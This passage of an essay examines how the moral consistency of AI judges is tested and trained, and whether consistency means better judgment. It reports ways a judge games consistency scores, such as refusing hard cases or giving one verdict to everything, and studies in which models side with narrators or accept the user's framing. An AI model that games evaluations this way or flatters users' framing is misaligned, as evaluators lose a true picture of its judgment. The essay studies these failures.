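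*Incoherent by Design*, from August 2026, reports contradiction rates of up to 78% between a model's answers within one school of ethics. The researchers tested three small models, with about 7, 8 and 20 billion parameters, on four scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts meant to suggest thinking in terms of duty, three for utilitarian thinking and three for virtue ethics. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for necessity, possibility and obligation, and the researchers looked for contradictions between them. Each model had only three pairs of answers to compare per scenario and school.

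The 78% figure is seven out of nine pairs, from all three models on one scenario with the prompts about duty. Across all scenarios and schools, the published rates come to about 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or 18%.

Even some of these are doubtful. In the scenario with the 78% rate, a dying woman with dementia asks where her husband is, and her child says he is at the grocery store, although he died five years ago. One prompt says this lie violates a duty to tell the truth and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another says telling the truth would put a rule above protecting her and asks the same question. The two prompts ask about opposite acts, so a judge could answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other without changing any moral view.

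The utilitarian prompts have a different flaw. According to one, funding small rural libraries would do far more good than adding convenience for city dwellers. According to another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian ought to respond to these prompts differently because they describe different consequences.

| | Madur, May 2026 | *Incoherent by Design*, August 2026 |
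|---|---|---|
| Models | Five large, recent models | Three small models |
| What changes | The wording of the question | The argument attached to the case, and sometimes the act in question |
| What counts as inconsistent | A different verdict | A logical conflict between two full answers |
| Comparisons | Ten pairs per model and setting | Three pairs per model, scenario and school |
| Result | 0% to 10% of pairs inconsistent | 18% of pairs inconsistent overall, 78% in the worst scenario |

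Both results can be true, because a model may keep its verdict when someone rewords a question and still give conflicting reasons when someone argues for one side. The difficulty of the cases probably also matters. All five of Madur's models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios without reasoning, so most of the scenarios were probably easy. Lee and colleagues found omission bias in about 30% of the scenarios they had selected because ethical theories clashed over them, but in only about 12% of those they left out.

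### Reversing the options

To test for order effects, the tester reverses the order of the options and counts how often the choice changes. The options' labels can distort this count. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the way earlier studies presented the options confounded their results, and that models were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

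Reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of verdicts in the model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues went on to train. Researchers now commonly show every pair in both orders, as in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), where models chose the worse of two wrongs. This cancels the effect of order in the averages, but a user who asks only once still gets a verdict that may depend on the order. It is not yet clear whether order affects models' moral judgments more than people's.

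Judges may also change their verdict when the options are reordered because they see a tie, as in Sophie's choice between her children, but have to name one. Letting them answer "neither has a stronger claim" would distinguish them from judges whose moral view really depends on the order.

### Asking for "yes" or "no"

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas can depend on whether "yes" or "no" stands for a given course of action, and that people's answers are affected far less. When asked separately whether they approve of something and whether they oppose it, models too often answer "yes" to both or "no" to both.

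*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* investigates the cause of this bias in ten more recent models, using 20 dilemmas and more than 1.3 million questions. In each dilemma, one course of action does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The basic measure is how much more often a model chooses that course when "yes" endorses it than when "no" does. A score of 0 means the wording makes no difference.

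With reasoning off and "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, meaning it was 91 percentage points less likely to choose a course of action when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". The model might have been avoiding either the word or the first position, so the test also put "no" first. Its score in that order was about −0.49, calculated from the published figures. Half the sum of the two scores gives the effect of the word, −0.70, and half the difference gives the effect of the position, −0.21. These estimates come from fewer complete sets of answers than planned, but the effect of the word is very large.

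This kind of balancing can still miss a bias. When the answers had neutral labels such as A and B, GPT-5.6-Luna favoured whichever answer affirmed the question, with a score of 0.42. In the simpler test, with "yes" first, it scored only −0.08. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden the preference there.

Reasoning reduced the effects of wording but did not eliminate them all. Sonnet 4.5's score moved 0.70 closer to zero, and Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. In general, wording mattered most where a model was nearly undecided and hardly at all where it had a firm view, so a test of easy cases will miss most of these effects.

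Letting models answer in their own words seems to be the best remedy. Two other models then read each answer and recorded which course it chose. Both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. The results also closely matched the models' graded ratings of each course.

The wording of the questions can spoil this test too, because "approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites. Someone who considers an act merely permissible can consistently answer "no" when asked whether they approve of it and "no" when asked whether they oppose it. Expressivists face the same problem when they try to explain "not wrong". It would be safer to ask whether the act is wrong and whether it is permissible.

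The bias toward a particular word also casts some doubt on the test with the deer. In that test, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model that is simply biased toward the word "no" would appear to be biased toward inaction.

### Changing who the people are

In a demographic test, the tester changes someone's name, sex, race or other traits and counts the cases in which the verdict changes. Madur used ten scenarios with three variants each. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.1 went from three inconsistent scenarios to one, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 went from two to one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had one either way. No model changed by more than two scenarios, and the count doesn't show which groups received the harsher verdicts.

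The traits Madur varied include criminal history and occupation as well as race and religion. A doctor at the scene of an accident may have duties that a passer-by doesn't, so it could be correct for the verdict to change with occupation.

Whether age should matter is especially hard to settle. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that in a triage task, before anyone tried to influence the models, GPT-5.2 favoured the young over the old 57% of the time and Grok 4.1 did so 90% of the time. If age is irrelevant, Grok is more biased, but if doctors should save the patient with more years to live, Grok may be applying a sound principle more reliably.

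That gender should not affect the verdict is less disputed in most moral cases. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that how often models called behaviour fair or unfair varied systematically with the gender and pronouns in a sentence. The effects of changing names are harder to interpret, because names that signal race also signal social class and familiarity, and no test that relies on names can fully separate them (*AgentFairBench*, 2026).

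Testers can at least measure how much of an effect comes from changing a name at all. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes one version that changes only the patient's sex and another that replaces a name with one from the same group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". It also measures how much the answers vary between identical runs. If replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah" changed as many decisions as replacing "female" with "male", the tester couldn't attribute the second set of changes to the patient's sex.

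A judge can also pass such a test without being fair. *Belief-Sim* (2026) points out that a model may respond to traits correlated with a group even if it ignores the group's name. A model may also be even-handed only when a group is named openly. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) describes a check for this, using 100 dilemmas in three versions that state a person's identity, omit it, or require the model to infer it from a logic puzzle. The analysis can be limited to puzzles the model solved, so that a difference between versions doesn't just reflect a failure to identify the person.

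### Setting a principle against a case

A tester can also keep the case unchanged, ask the judge for a general principle, and count the verdicts that break it. The main difficulty is that people state principles loosely. Someone who says that lying is wrong may already accept lies that keep a surprise party secret or comfort a dying parent, so the tester should ask about exceptions before counting violations.

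It also matters whether the judge accepted the principle. The prompts in *Incoherent by Design* suggest a school of ethics but don't name it or include an instruction to adopt it. One model answered a prompt about duty by weighing Kantian ethics, consequences and compassion against each other. If two such answers conflict, the model hasn't necessarily broken a principle it had accepted.

Stating a principle first may make verdicts more consistent. When Lee and colleagues had models state a general principle before answering, the models favoured the same outcome in both versions of a scenario more often and said "no" to both less often, but they also said "yes" to both more often. Asking models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it increased omission bias, perhaps because the models then defended their first answer.

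The same method partly solves the problem of relevant differences. Before replacing the brother with a colleague, the tester can ask the judge, in a separate conversation, whether kinship matters in such a case. If the judge reliably says that it doesn't and then changes the verdict, the judge is inconsistent by Hare's standard, whatever the tester thinks about kinship. If the judge says that it does matter, changing the verdict is consistent, though the judge may still be wrong about kinship.

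A constructivist like Street gives considerable weight to the judge's own view of what matters, provided it fits the judge's deeper values. A realist will add that the judge and the tester could both be mistaken about what matters. The method is also limited because a judge who openly says that race matters would pass. A tester looking for racism therefore has to decide that race is irrelevant and defend that as a moral claim.

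## Whether training for consistency improves moral judgment

A judge can pass a consistency test for trivial reasons, so developers who train an AI model to be more consistent also need to check whether its verdicts have improved.

### Cheap ways to score well

Several changes make a judge look more consistent without improving its grasp of any case:

- Give one answer to everything, such as "not wrong".
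- Remove sampling, so that even a nearly undecided model gives the same verdict on almost every run.
- Refuse hard cases. Suppose a judge reverses itself on 5% of 80 easy cases and 40% of 20 hard ones, which makes 12% overall. If it refuses the hard cases and the tester ignores refusals, the rate falls to 5%.
- Take a majority vote over many runs.

Some tests can detect some of the judges that give the same answer every time. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) uses a score based on reversing the order of two options, and a model that always picks "A" scores 0. But reversing the options won't detect a judge who always answers "not wrong". To detect that judge, the tester needs cases that deserve different verdicts, such as a murder and a walk in the park, and so has to take a moral view.

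### What a majority vote does

Suppose a judge has the same chance, p, of being right about a case on each of 15 independent runs. The majority is right if at least eight runs are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula, which for 15 runs is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(15, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 8 to 15

C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 15.

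| Chance that one run is right | Chance that the majority is right | Chance that two single runs agree | Chance that two majority votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 52% | 66% |
| 40% | 21% | 52% | 66% |

Voting increases the judge's consistency equally in both rows but improves its accuracy only in the first. With 101 runs, the majority would be right about 98% of the time in the first row and 2% in the second.

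The overall effect depends on the mix of cases. If a judge is right 60% of the time on 70 cases and 40% of the time on another 30, voting raises the expected number of right verdicts from 54 to about 61. With 30 cases of the first kind and 70 of the second, voting lowers the expected number from 46 to about 39. Consistency rises by the same amount with either mix, so a tester without an answer key can't tell from that rise whether voting helped.

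### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers can also build the vote into training by having the model answer each question many times and rewarding the answers that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this drives the probability of the most common answer towards 100%, whether or not the answer is right. In mathematics experiments, *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement between runs rose much faster under this reward than under training on the correct answers.

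The results vary a good deal between models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that only models specialised in mathematics improved. Another model got better at science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting, but stable accuracy with a method that adds rephrased questions.

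However, training on wrong majority answers does less damage than one might expect. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, note that developers train a model on many questions at once, and every question affects the same parameters. They calculated that training on a given question accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. If the mistakes on different questions are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the model can even learn the right answer to a question when its majority answer was wrong.

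Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation on mathematics problems by corrupting the rewards. Reversing up to 30% of the rewards at random hardly changed the direction of the training, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length ruined it. They expect majority-vote training to fail where a model's mistakes have something in common, as with widespread misconceptions.

Moral mistakes probably have something in common. For example, if a model too readily excuses the person telling the story, its majority verdicts will be wrong in the same direction across many cases, and training on them would strengthen that bias.

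### A model trained on its own moral arguments

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test of whether consistency and moral judgment improve together. They hoped that a model trained to argue well about moral dilemmas would also judge them well.

The dilemmas came from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model extracted 185 candidate dilemmas and translated each into logical statements about the situation and two duties. A solver, a program that checks whether statements can all be true together, then confirmed that in 156 of the candidates the agent could fulfil either duty but not both.

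The check excludes easy compromises, but it doesn't show that the cases are genuine moral dilemmas, because the logical statements can't express that one duty outweighs the other. A case where keeping a promise to meet a friend for lunch meant letting somebody drown would pass the check.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues combined each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, including Kantian and utilitarian ethics, to make 780 prompts. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments for each prompt. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders, making 56 comparisons per prompt. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The training reinforced the arguments that did best in these comparisons.

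The researchers then tested the model on material it hadn't trained on. They also tried the untrained model with four worked examples in the prompt, chosen to suit each test.

| Result | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are in reverse order (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party that is | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
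| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable test |

Training more than halved the order effect. The model gave hedged advice in 6.2% of its replies, down from 25.5%, and used "must" and "should" more and "because" less. But it was no better at resisting the narrator's side of the story, and it was slightly worse at matching fables to their morals.

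The worked examples reduced the order effect more than training did and cost almost nothing. But they made the model accept the user's framing far more often, and it called 32 of 587 clear-cut cases irresolvable, up from 5. With four random examples, order changed only 4.3% of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of replies and called 103 of the clear-cut cases irresolvable.

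De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the most readily available premise, usually the user's. That would explain why decisiveness and acceptance of framing rose together, but they didn't test whether one rose with the other during training.

Two variants of the training each changed one thing. The main run adjusted only the model's visible answers, not its private reasoning. Adjusting both recovered 2.1 points of accuracy on the fables, but the model accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often than after the main run. Replacing the novels with invented dilemmas made little difference to the order effect. Both variants sided with the narrator about four points more often than the main version did, so neither change solved the problem.

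These results are good evidence that one kind of consistency can improve without moral judgment improving, but weaker evidence that judgment got worse. The fables have reference answers, but choosing a fable's moral partly tests reading. The framing figures come from the model rating its own replies. A larger model from the same family also measured an increase, but its figures were different (54.3% to 58.6%), so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

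Siding with the narrator is also partly a failure of consistency. The researchers presented each conflict from both sides and counted the cases in which the model backed whoever was speaking. In those cases, its two verdicts on the same dispute conflicted unless both people were blameless. Training therefore reduced the inconsistency caused by the order of the options but left in place the inconsistency caused by changing the narrator.

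Even the reduction in order effects was limited to the model's own moral verdicts. When the model compared arguments written by people, the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

The study has other limits. The training rewarded good arguments, and greater consistency was a by-product. Rewarding consistency directly might have different effects. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, on a model far smaller than the best current ones. The larger model was much less sensitive to order when judging arguments, but where it had a settled preference, it agreed with people only slightly more often (80.4% against 78.5%). Nobody knows whether training a frontier model this way would have the same result.

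### Coherence in place of correct answers

Other researchers have used consistency to find correct answers when they have no labels, meaning no record of which answers are right. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. They gave a model each question with each answer attached and recorded its internal activity. They then fitted a simple formula, called a probe, that turned this activity into a probability that the answer was true. For probabilities p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no", the probe had to minimise:

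(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that gave 0.5 for everything would otherwise score perfectly. The second penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. But the penalty stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped everywhere, just as a moral judge who reversed every verdict would be as consistent as before. Burns and colleagues therefore used the correct answers to decide which was "true" and which was "false".

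Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much broader, because a probe can get zero penalty by tracking any division of questions into two groups, even one unrelated to truth. It only has to give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 in one group, and the reverse in the other.

This shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether the method finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and looked for probes that would tell positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion.

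Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, required more than logical consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the model assigns each label a high probability given all the others, and α sets how much this adds to the score. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that best fits the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, especially early on, some that lower it.

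An example from Wen and colleagues uses four claims: that lying is less harmful than honesty, that honesty is less harmful than lying, and a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. The only logical requirement is that exactly one claim in each pair be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Because of what it has already learned about harm, the model favors the set in which honesty and correct code are less harmful.

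The method did very well where Wen and colleagues could check the answers. The table compares models trained on the method's labels with models trained on labels from other sources.

| Task | Trained on coherent labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% with labels from people |

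Wen and colleagues also asked people to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The people's labels contained no contradictions but were right only 60% of the time, while the method's were right about 80% of the time. Removing the check for contradictions often barely lowered the method's best results, though it made some searches give everything the same label. Most of the benefit therefore came from fitting the labels to concepts the model had already learned. The method failed when nothing in the task pointed the model to the right concept. It did no better than chance when the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun.

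### What this implies for moral verdicts

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied the same method to moral questions. On a sample of everyday moral claims, the method's labels matched people's judgments at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. Agreement was lower on utilitarian comparisons, where it rose from 52% to 60% for one small model. The error rate on statements about the human rights of different groups fell to 4.1%, from about 12% when the researchers simply asked the untuned models.

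Alizadeh and colleagues call agreement with these labels accuracy, but the labels record what people think. Many come from collections that leave out cases on which people disagreed. The results show that coherence can recover familiar moral opinions without anyone supplying them, which is useful, but they don't show that it can correct those opinions.

Harder tests give more reason for caution. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether label-free methods could tell which political statements were factually correct. Almost all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. They were also about as confident about political value judgments as about arithmetic. The study didn't include Wen and colleagues' full method, but it did include one that needs less computation and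 produces similarly accurate labels.

Researchers can discover such a failure in mathematics by checking the answers. A model judging ethical cases could sort them by what its training text most often approves of and still produce coherent labels. If someone had trained a model on the writings of a slave-owning society, the method would probably have labelled slavery "not wrong". A realist would call that a mistake, though on Ryan's coherence theory the label might have been correct.

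## How to choose between a more consistent judge and a less consistent one

Suppose a company wants an AI judge to rule on employees who have read other people's messages. It tests two judges on 100 pairs of morally equivalent cases. Judge A gives the same verdict on both cases in every pair, but Judge B gives different verdicts in 20 pairs.

In 30 of the pairs, the employees read the messages to protect the owner. Suppose for now that they did nothing wrong. A condemns all 60 employees. B condemns both employees in 5 of these pairs, one employee in 20 pairs and neither in the other 5. Both judges are right about the remaining 70 pairs. A therefore makes 60 mistakes in 200 verdicts (30%), and B makes 30 (15%).

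### The realist's choice

A realist should choose B, unless its mistakes are on average more than twice as serious as A's. But the company has no answer key, so it can't see that A makes twice as many mistakes. It sees only that B split 20 pairs, which proves that B is wrong at least 10% of the time, and that A split none, which doesn't show how often A is wrong. If the company goes by consistency, it will choose A.

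The company should first look at the cases on which the judges disagree, since one of them must be wrong about each. In all 30, A condemned an employee whom B cleared. Somebody still has to decide which judge was right. Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, imagine a "moral microscope", an AI that detects moral facts, and point out that people could verify its answers only against their other values, principles and cases. The company's reviewers have no better way to check the judges' verdicts, and they may share A's mistake.

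B's inconsistency also helps the company find some of B's mistakes, whereas nothing in A's verdicts shows where A's mistakes are. If the company runs B on both versions of every case and sends the split pairs to reviewers who decide them correctly, only 10 mistakes remain (5%).

Alternatively, the company can record B's verdict on one case in each pair and apply it to the other. B will then never split a pair and will still make 30 mistakes on average. Someone must recognise the equivalent cases, but that is probably easier than finding and correcting A's 60 mistakes.

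### What the constructivist needs to know

For a constructivist, A's 60 verdicts are mistakes only if they don't follow from the relevant standpoint. The company therefore has to decide whose standpoint counts and find out what follows from it. Suppose all the staff share that standpoint and, as on Street's view, the deeper value settles a conflict. The table counts the verdicts that don't follow from the standpoint, assuming that the reviewers get the split pairs right and decline to give a verdict when none follows.

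| Deeper value | A | B | B, with reviewers for split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting people from danger | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Privacy | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Neither | 60 | 60 | 20 |

If privacy is the deeper value, the protective readers did act wrongly, so judge A was right in all 60 cases and judge B was still wrong in the 30 it cleared. If neither value is deeper, no verdict follows, and both judges claim too much in all 60 cases.

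The judges split the same number of pairs in every row, so the company can't use their consistency to work out which row it is in. The company would learn more by asking what the staff would give up for privacy, and whether they would still insist on it if a colleague's life were at risk. A constructivist who prefers Rawls's approach would instead ask which rule free and equal people would choose, and one who prefers Korsgaard's would ask which rule each person could will as a law.

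### What the expressivist needs to know

An expressivist who says that A got 60 cases wrong is disagreeing with A's verdicts, so she first has to decide whether she endorses disapproval of protective readers. If she does, A is the better judge. If she doesn't, she rejects 60 of A's verdicts and 30 of B's, but she may still value A's steady guidance.

Suppose each verdict she rejects counts as 1 point against a judge, and each split pair adds *g* points because it leaves people unsure what to expect. A then has 60 points against it and B has 30 + 20*g*, so A is better only if *g* is more than 1.5. The uncertainty from one split pair would have to be worse than one and a half bad verdicts, on top of the bad verdict the pair already contains. She can also get steady guidance from B by recording its verdicts, which brings its total back to about 30.

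The value of a judge's consistency depends on the rule people learn to expect. Employees who know A's rule can avoid punishment by leaving other people's phones alone, but some will then do nothing when a colleague is in danger.

### Whether consistency is an improvement if other things are equal

The three accounts do not all favour the more consistent judge when other things are equal. For a realist, the obvious thing to hold equal is accuracy. The version of B that repeats its recorded verdicts never splits a pair, but on average it is no closer to the truth than B, and its mistakes are harder to find. If B instead became consistent by correcting the mistake in each split pair, it would improve, but only because it had become more accurate. A realist who prefers the more consistent of two equally accurate judges therefore needs another reason, such as fairness to the two employees.

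Constructivists can use the same argument, with "follows from the standpoint" in place of "true", only if they compare the judges by the same standpoint. They can't do this when the standpoint itself becomes more coherent. If the staff stop caring about privacy, for example, their values conflict less, but different verdicts are now correct. Each set of verdicts may be better when judged by the standpoint it follows from.

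The claim works best for expressivists. If we endorse as many of one judge's verdicts as the other's, the more consistent judge usually makes it easier for people to plan. To prefer that judge, we still have to assume that predictability doesn't make the verdicts we reject more harmful.

In practice, judges often become more consistent by changing in some other way that matters. A judge that ignores people's motives has fewer factors to weigh, so it may never give different verdicts on the two cases in a pair. But it will also treat a frightened brother and a nosy neighbour alike. The company's test can't reveal this fault unless the company adds pairs that differ in one relevant respect. Training can also have side effects. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reduced order effects but made their model slightly more likely to accept a user's framing.

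A judge can also become more consistent by denying real dilemmas. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) holds, like Williams, that two beliefs about values can conflict without either being false. Queloz therefore objects to researchers who extracted moral requirements from a language model and filtered them for consistency, because the filter could distort the model's representation of what matters.

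A model called Kaleido displays such conflicts. Given a lie that protects a friend's feelings, it lists considerations such as honesty and the friend's well-being, and scores each for relevance. But Queloz notes that the scores reflect how likely another model, GPT-4, was to mention a value, not how important that value is to the person who has to decide.

This is a good argument against discarding one of two conflicting values, but it doesn't justify B's different verdicts on paired cases, because a judge can recognise both privacy and safety and still give two equivalent employees the same verdict.

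### The artificial moral advisor

Some philosophers list consistency among the merits of an AI adviser. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that would advise people according to their own values, for example by finding a restaurant for someone who cares about animal welfare. They model it on the ideal observer that Roderick Firth described in 1952 to explain what moral statements mean. Firth's observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

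The advisor counts as consistent if it gives the same output whenever it has the same moral criteria, selects the same facts as relevant and receives the same kind of request. This requirement is weak, because an advisor that always overlooked the danger to the owner would meet it by selecting the same facts each time, even though they were the wrong ones. It could also give consistent advice to the coherent Caligula.

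Giubilini and Savulescu expect that their artificial moral advisor would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. They suggest that moral experts should help to programme basic filters, for instance against advice to kill or steal, which consistency alone can't rule out. They admit that killing and stealing are occasionally right.

Consistency does help with another aim, bringing people closer to reflective equilibrium. Someone who asks for utilitarian advice might hear that they should give away half their income. They could then become more generous, or decide that utilitarianism demands too much. But if the advisor says half today and a tenth tomorrow, the person can't tell what their principles imply.

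Because the advice depends on the user's values, two people in the same circumstances may rightly get opposite advice. Testing such an advisor with pairs of equivalent cases therefore requires keeping the user's values the same as well as the facts.

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that people don't have one stable set of values to enter. People's priorities change with context and experience, as some did after watching the video of George Floyd's murder. Liu and colleagues think this flexibility is often valuable. They add that some apparent inconsistencies make sense because praise and blame serve different purposes. People pay particular attention to what someone caused and intended when they blame, but care more about motive when they praise.

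This is a serious problem for an advisor that relies on old answers, but it doesn't show that all variation is valuable. A person who reconsiders after watching the video may have learned something, but nobody learns anything by reversing a verdict because the options came in a different order.

Giubilini and Savulescu have since accepted that earlier proposals treated personal morality as static. With several co-authors, they propose iSAGE, a language model that would learn a user's changing values from sources such as their writings, conversations and behaviour, and point out where their conduct doesn't match those values (*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024). Their example is Alex, who values her family but sees less of them after starting a demanding job. iSAGE might tell her that she is neglecting something she values, or that she now values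 her career more. Her behaviour alone can't show whether she has been inconsistent or her values have changed. Giubilini and colleagues would have iSAGE explain its reasoning and its confidence, and leave the judgment to her. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested such a system for this purpose.

Queloz worries that users would find it hard to stand up to an advisor with a perfect memory. Such an advisor could tell a user that they had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and that their present view was an outlier. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist, as it would be if it came from 30 close friends or the user's own journal.

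Lang is right if the question is what the user has usually valued. But someone who has just noticed a good objection to their old view should expect to disagree with all 132 earlier judgments. For a realist, those judgments are also far from being independent evidence of what is true.

How much the choice between judges matters depends on how people use their advice. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish deferring to an adviser from being inspired by one. In their example, a biologist hears a colleague's running joke that she got her statistics wrong, checks her draft and finds a real error. The colleague didn't need to be reliable, because the biologist checked for herself. Likewise, someone who thinks through B's two opposite verdicts may learn more than someone who reads A's single verdict. But an employee whose job depends on the verdict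 needs it to be right.

### One judge for millions of people

A popular AI judge may answer millions of people. If A is wrong about protective readers, it condemns all of them. B condemns only half, but it treats similar people unequally. Anyone who thinks this unfairness is bad in itself can count it as part of *g*.

One shared judge can also affect the same person many times. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that sharing training data reliably made decision-makers more likely to give bad outcomes to the same individuals. Sharing a model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone.

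Suppose ten employers each ask an AI judge whether an old incident should disqualify an applicant, and the correct answer is no. A single judge shared by all ten employers wrongly disqualifies 30% of applicants and always gives the same person the same verdict. Ten independent judges would each make that mistake 30% of the time.

| | One shared judge | Ten independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful rejections per applicant | 3 | 3 |
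| Applicants whom all ten employers reject | 30% | 0.0006% |
| Applicants whom at least one employer rejects | 30% | 97% |

People usually need only one job, so the independent judges are much better for hiring. But if a single harsh verdict were enough to ruin someone, as when any of ten websites might publish an accusation, the shared judge would ruin 30% of people and the independent judges would ruin 97%.

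Real alternatives are seldom this independent. Ten human employers with the same prejudice would also reject the same applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that relying on one algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion. It also finds that concern for people's control over their outcomes favours a single algorithm in some respects and a variety in others.

A shared mistake is easier to correct once found, because one change fixes it everywhere, but it may take longer to find. People who all hear the same verdict from A may treat their agreement as confirmation, whereas two employees who compare conflicting verdicts from B will know that something is wrong.

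### What to ask for before choosing

- A realist should ask for a sample of verdicts that reviewers have checked without seeing the judges' answers, including some on which the judges agree. It should include cases that deserve different verdicts, and the reviewers should record how serious each mistake is.
- A constructivist should ask whose standpoint counts, which of its values are deeper, and which verdicts follow from them.
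- An expressivist should ask which verdicts she would still endorse after imagining their effects on everyone involved. She also needs to know who will rely on them, and what conflicting verdicts would cost those people.
- If many people will use the judge, anyone choosing it should ask how many other decision-makers share it, whether one bad verdict is enough to do lasting harm, and whether people can appeal to somebody who doesn't use it.

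Someone unsure which account is right can look for an arrangement that does tolerably well on all of them. Averaging the results wouldn't work, because the accounts measure different things. In the company's case, that arrangement is probably B with human reviewers for the split pairs. It makes 10 mistakes whether protection or privacy matters more, while A makes 60 or none. This depends on the reviewers deciding the hard cases well, so the company should test them too.
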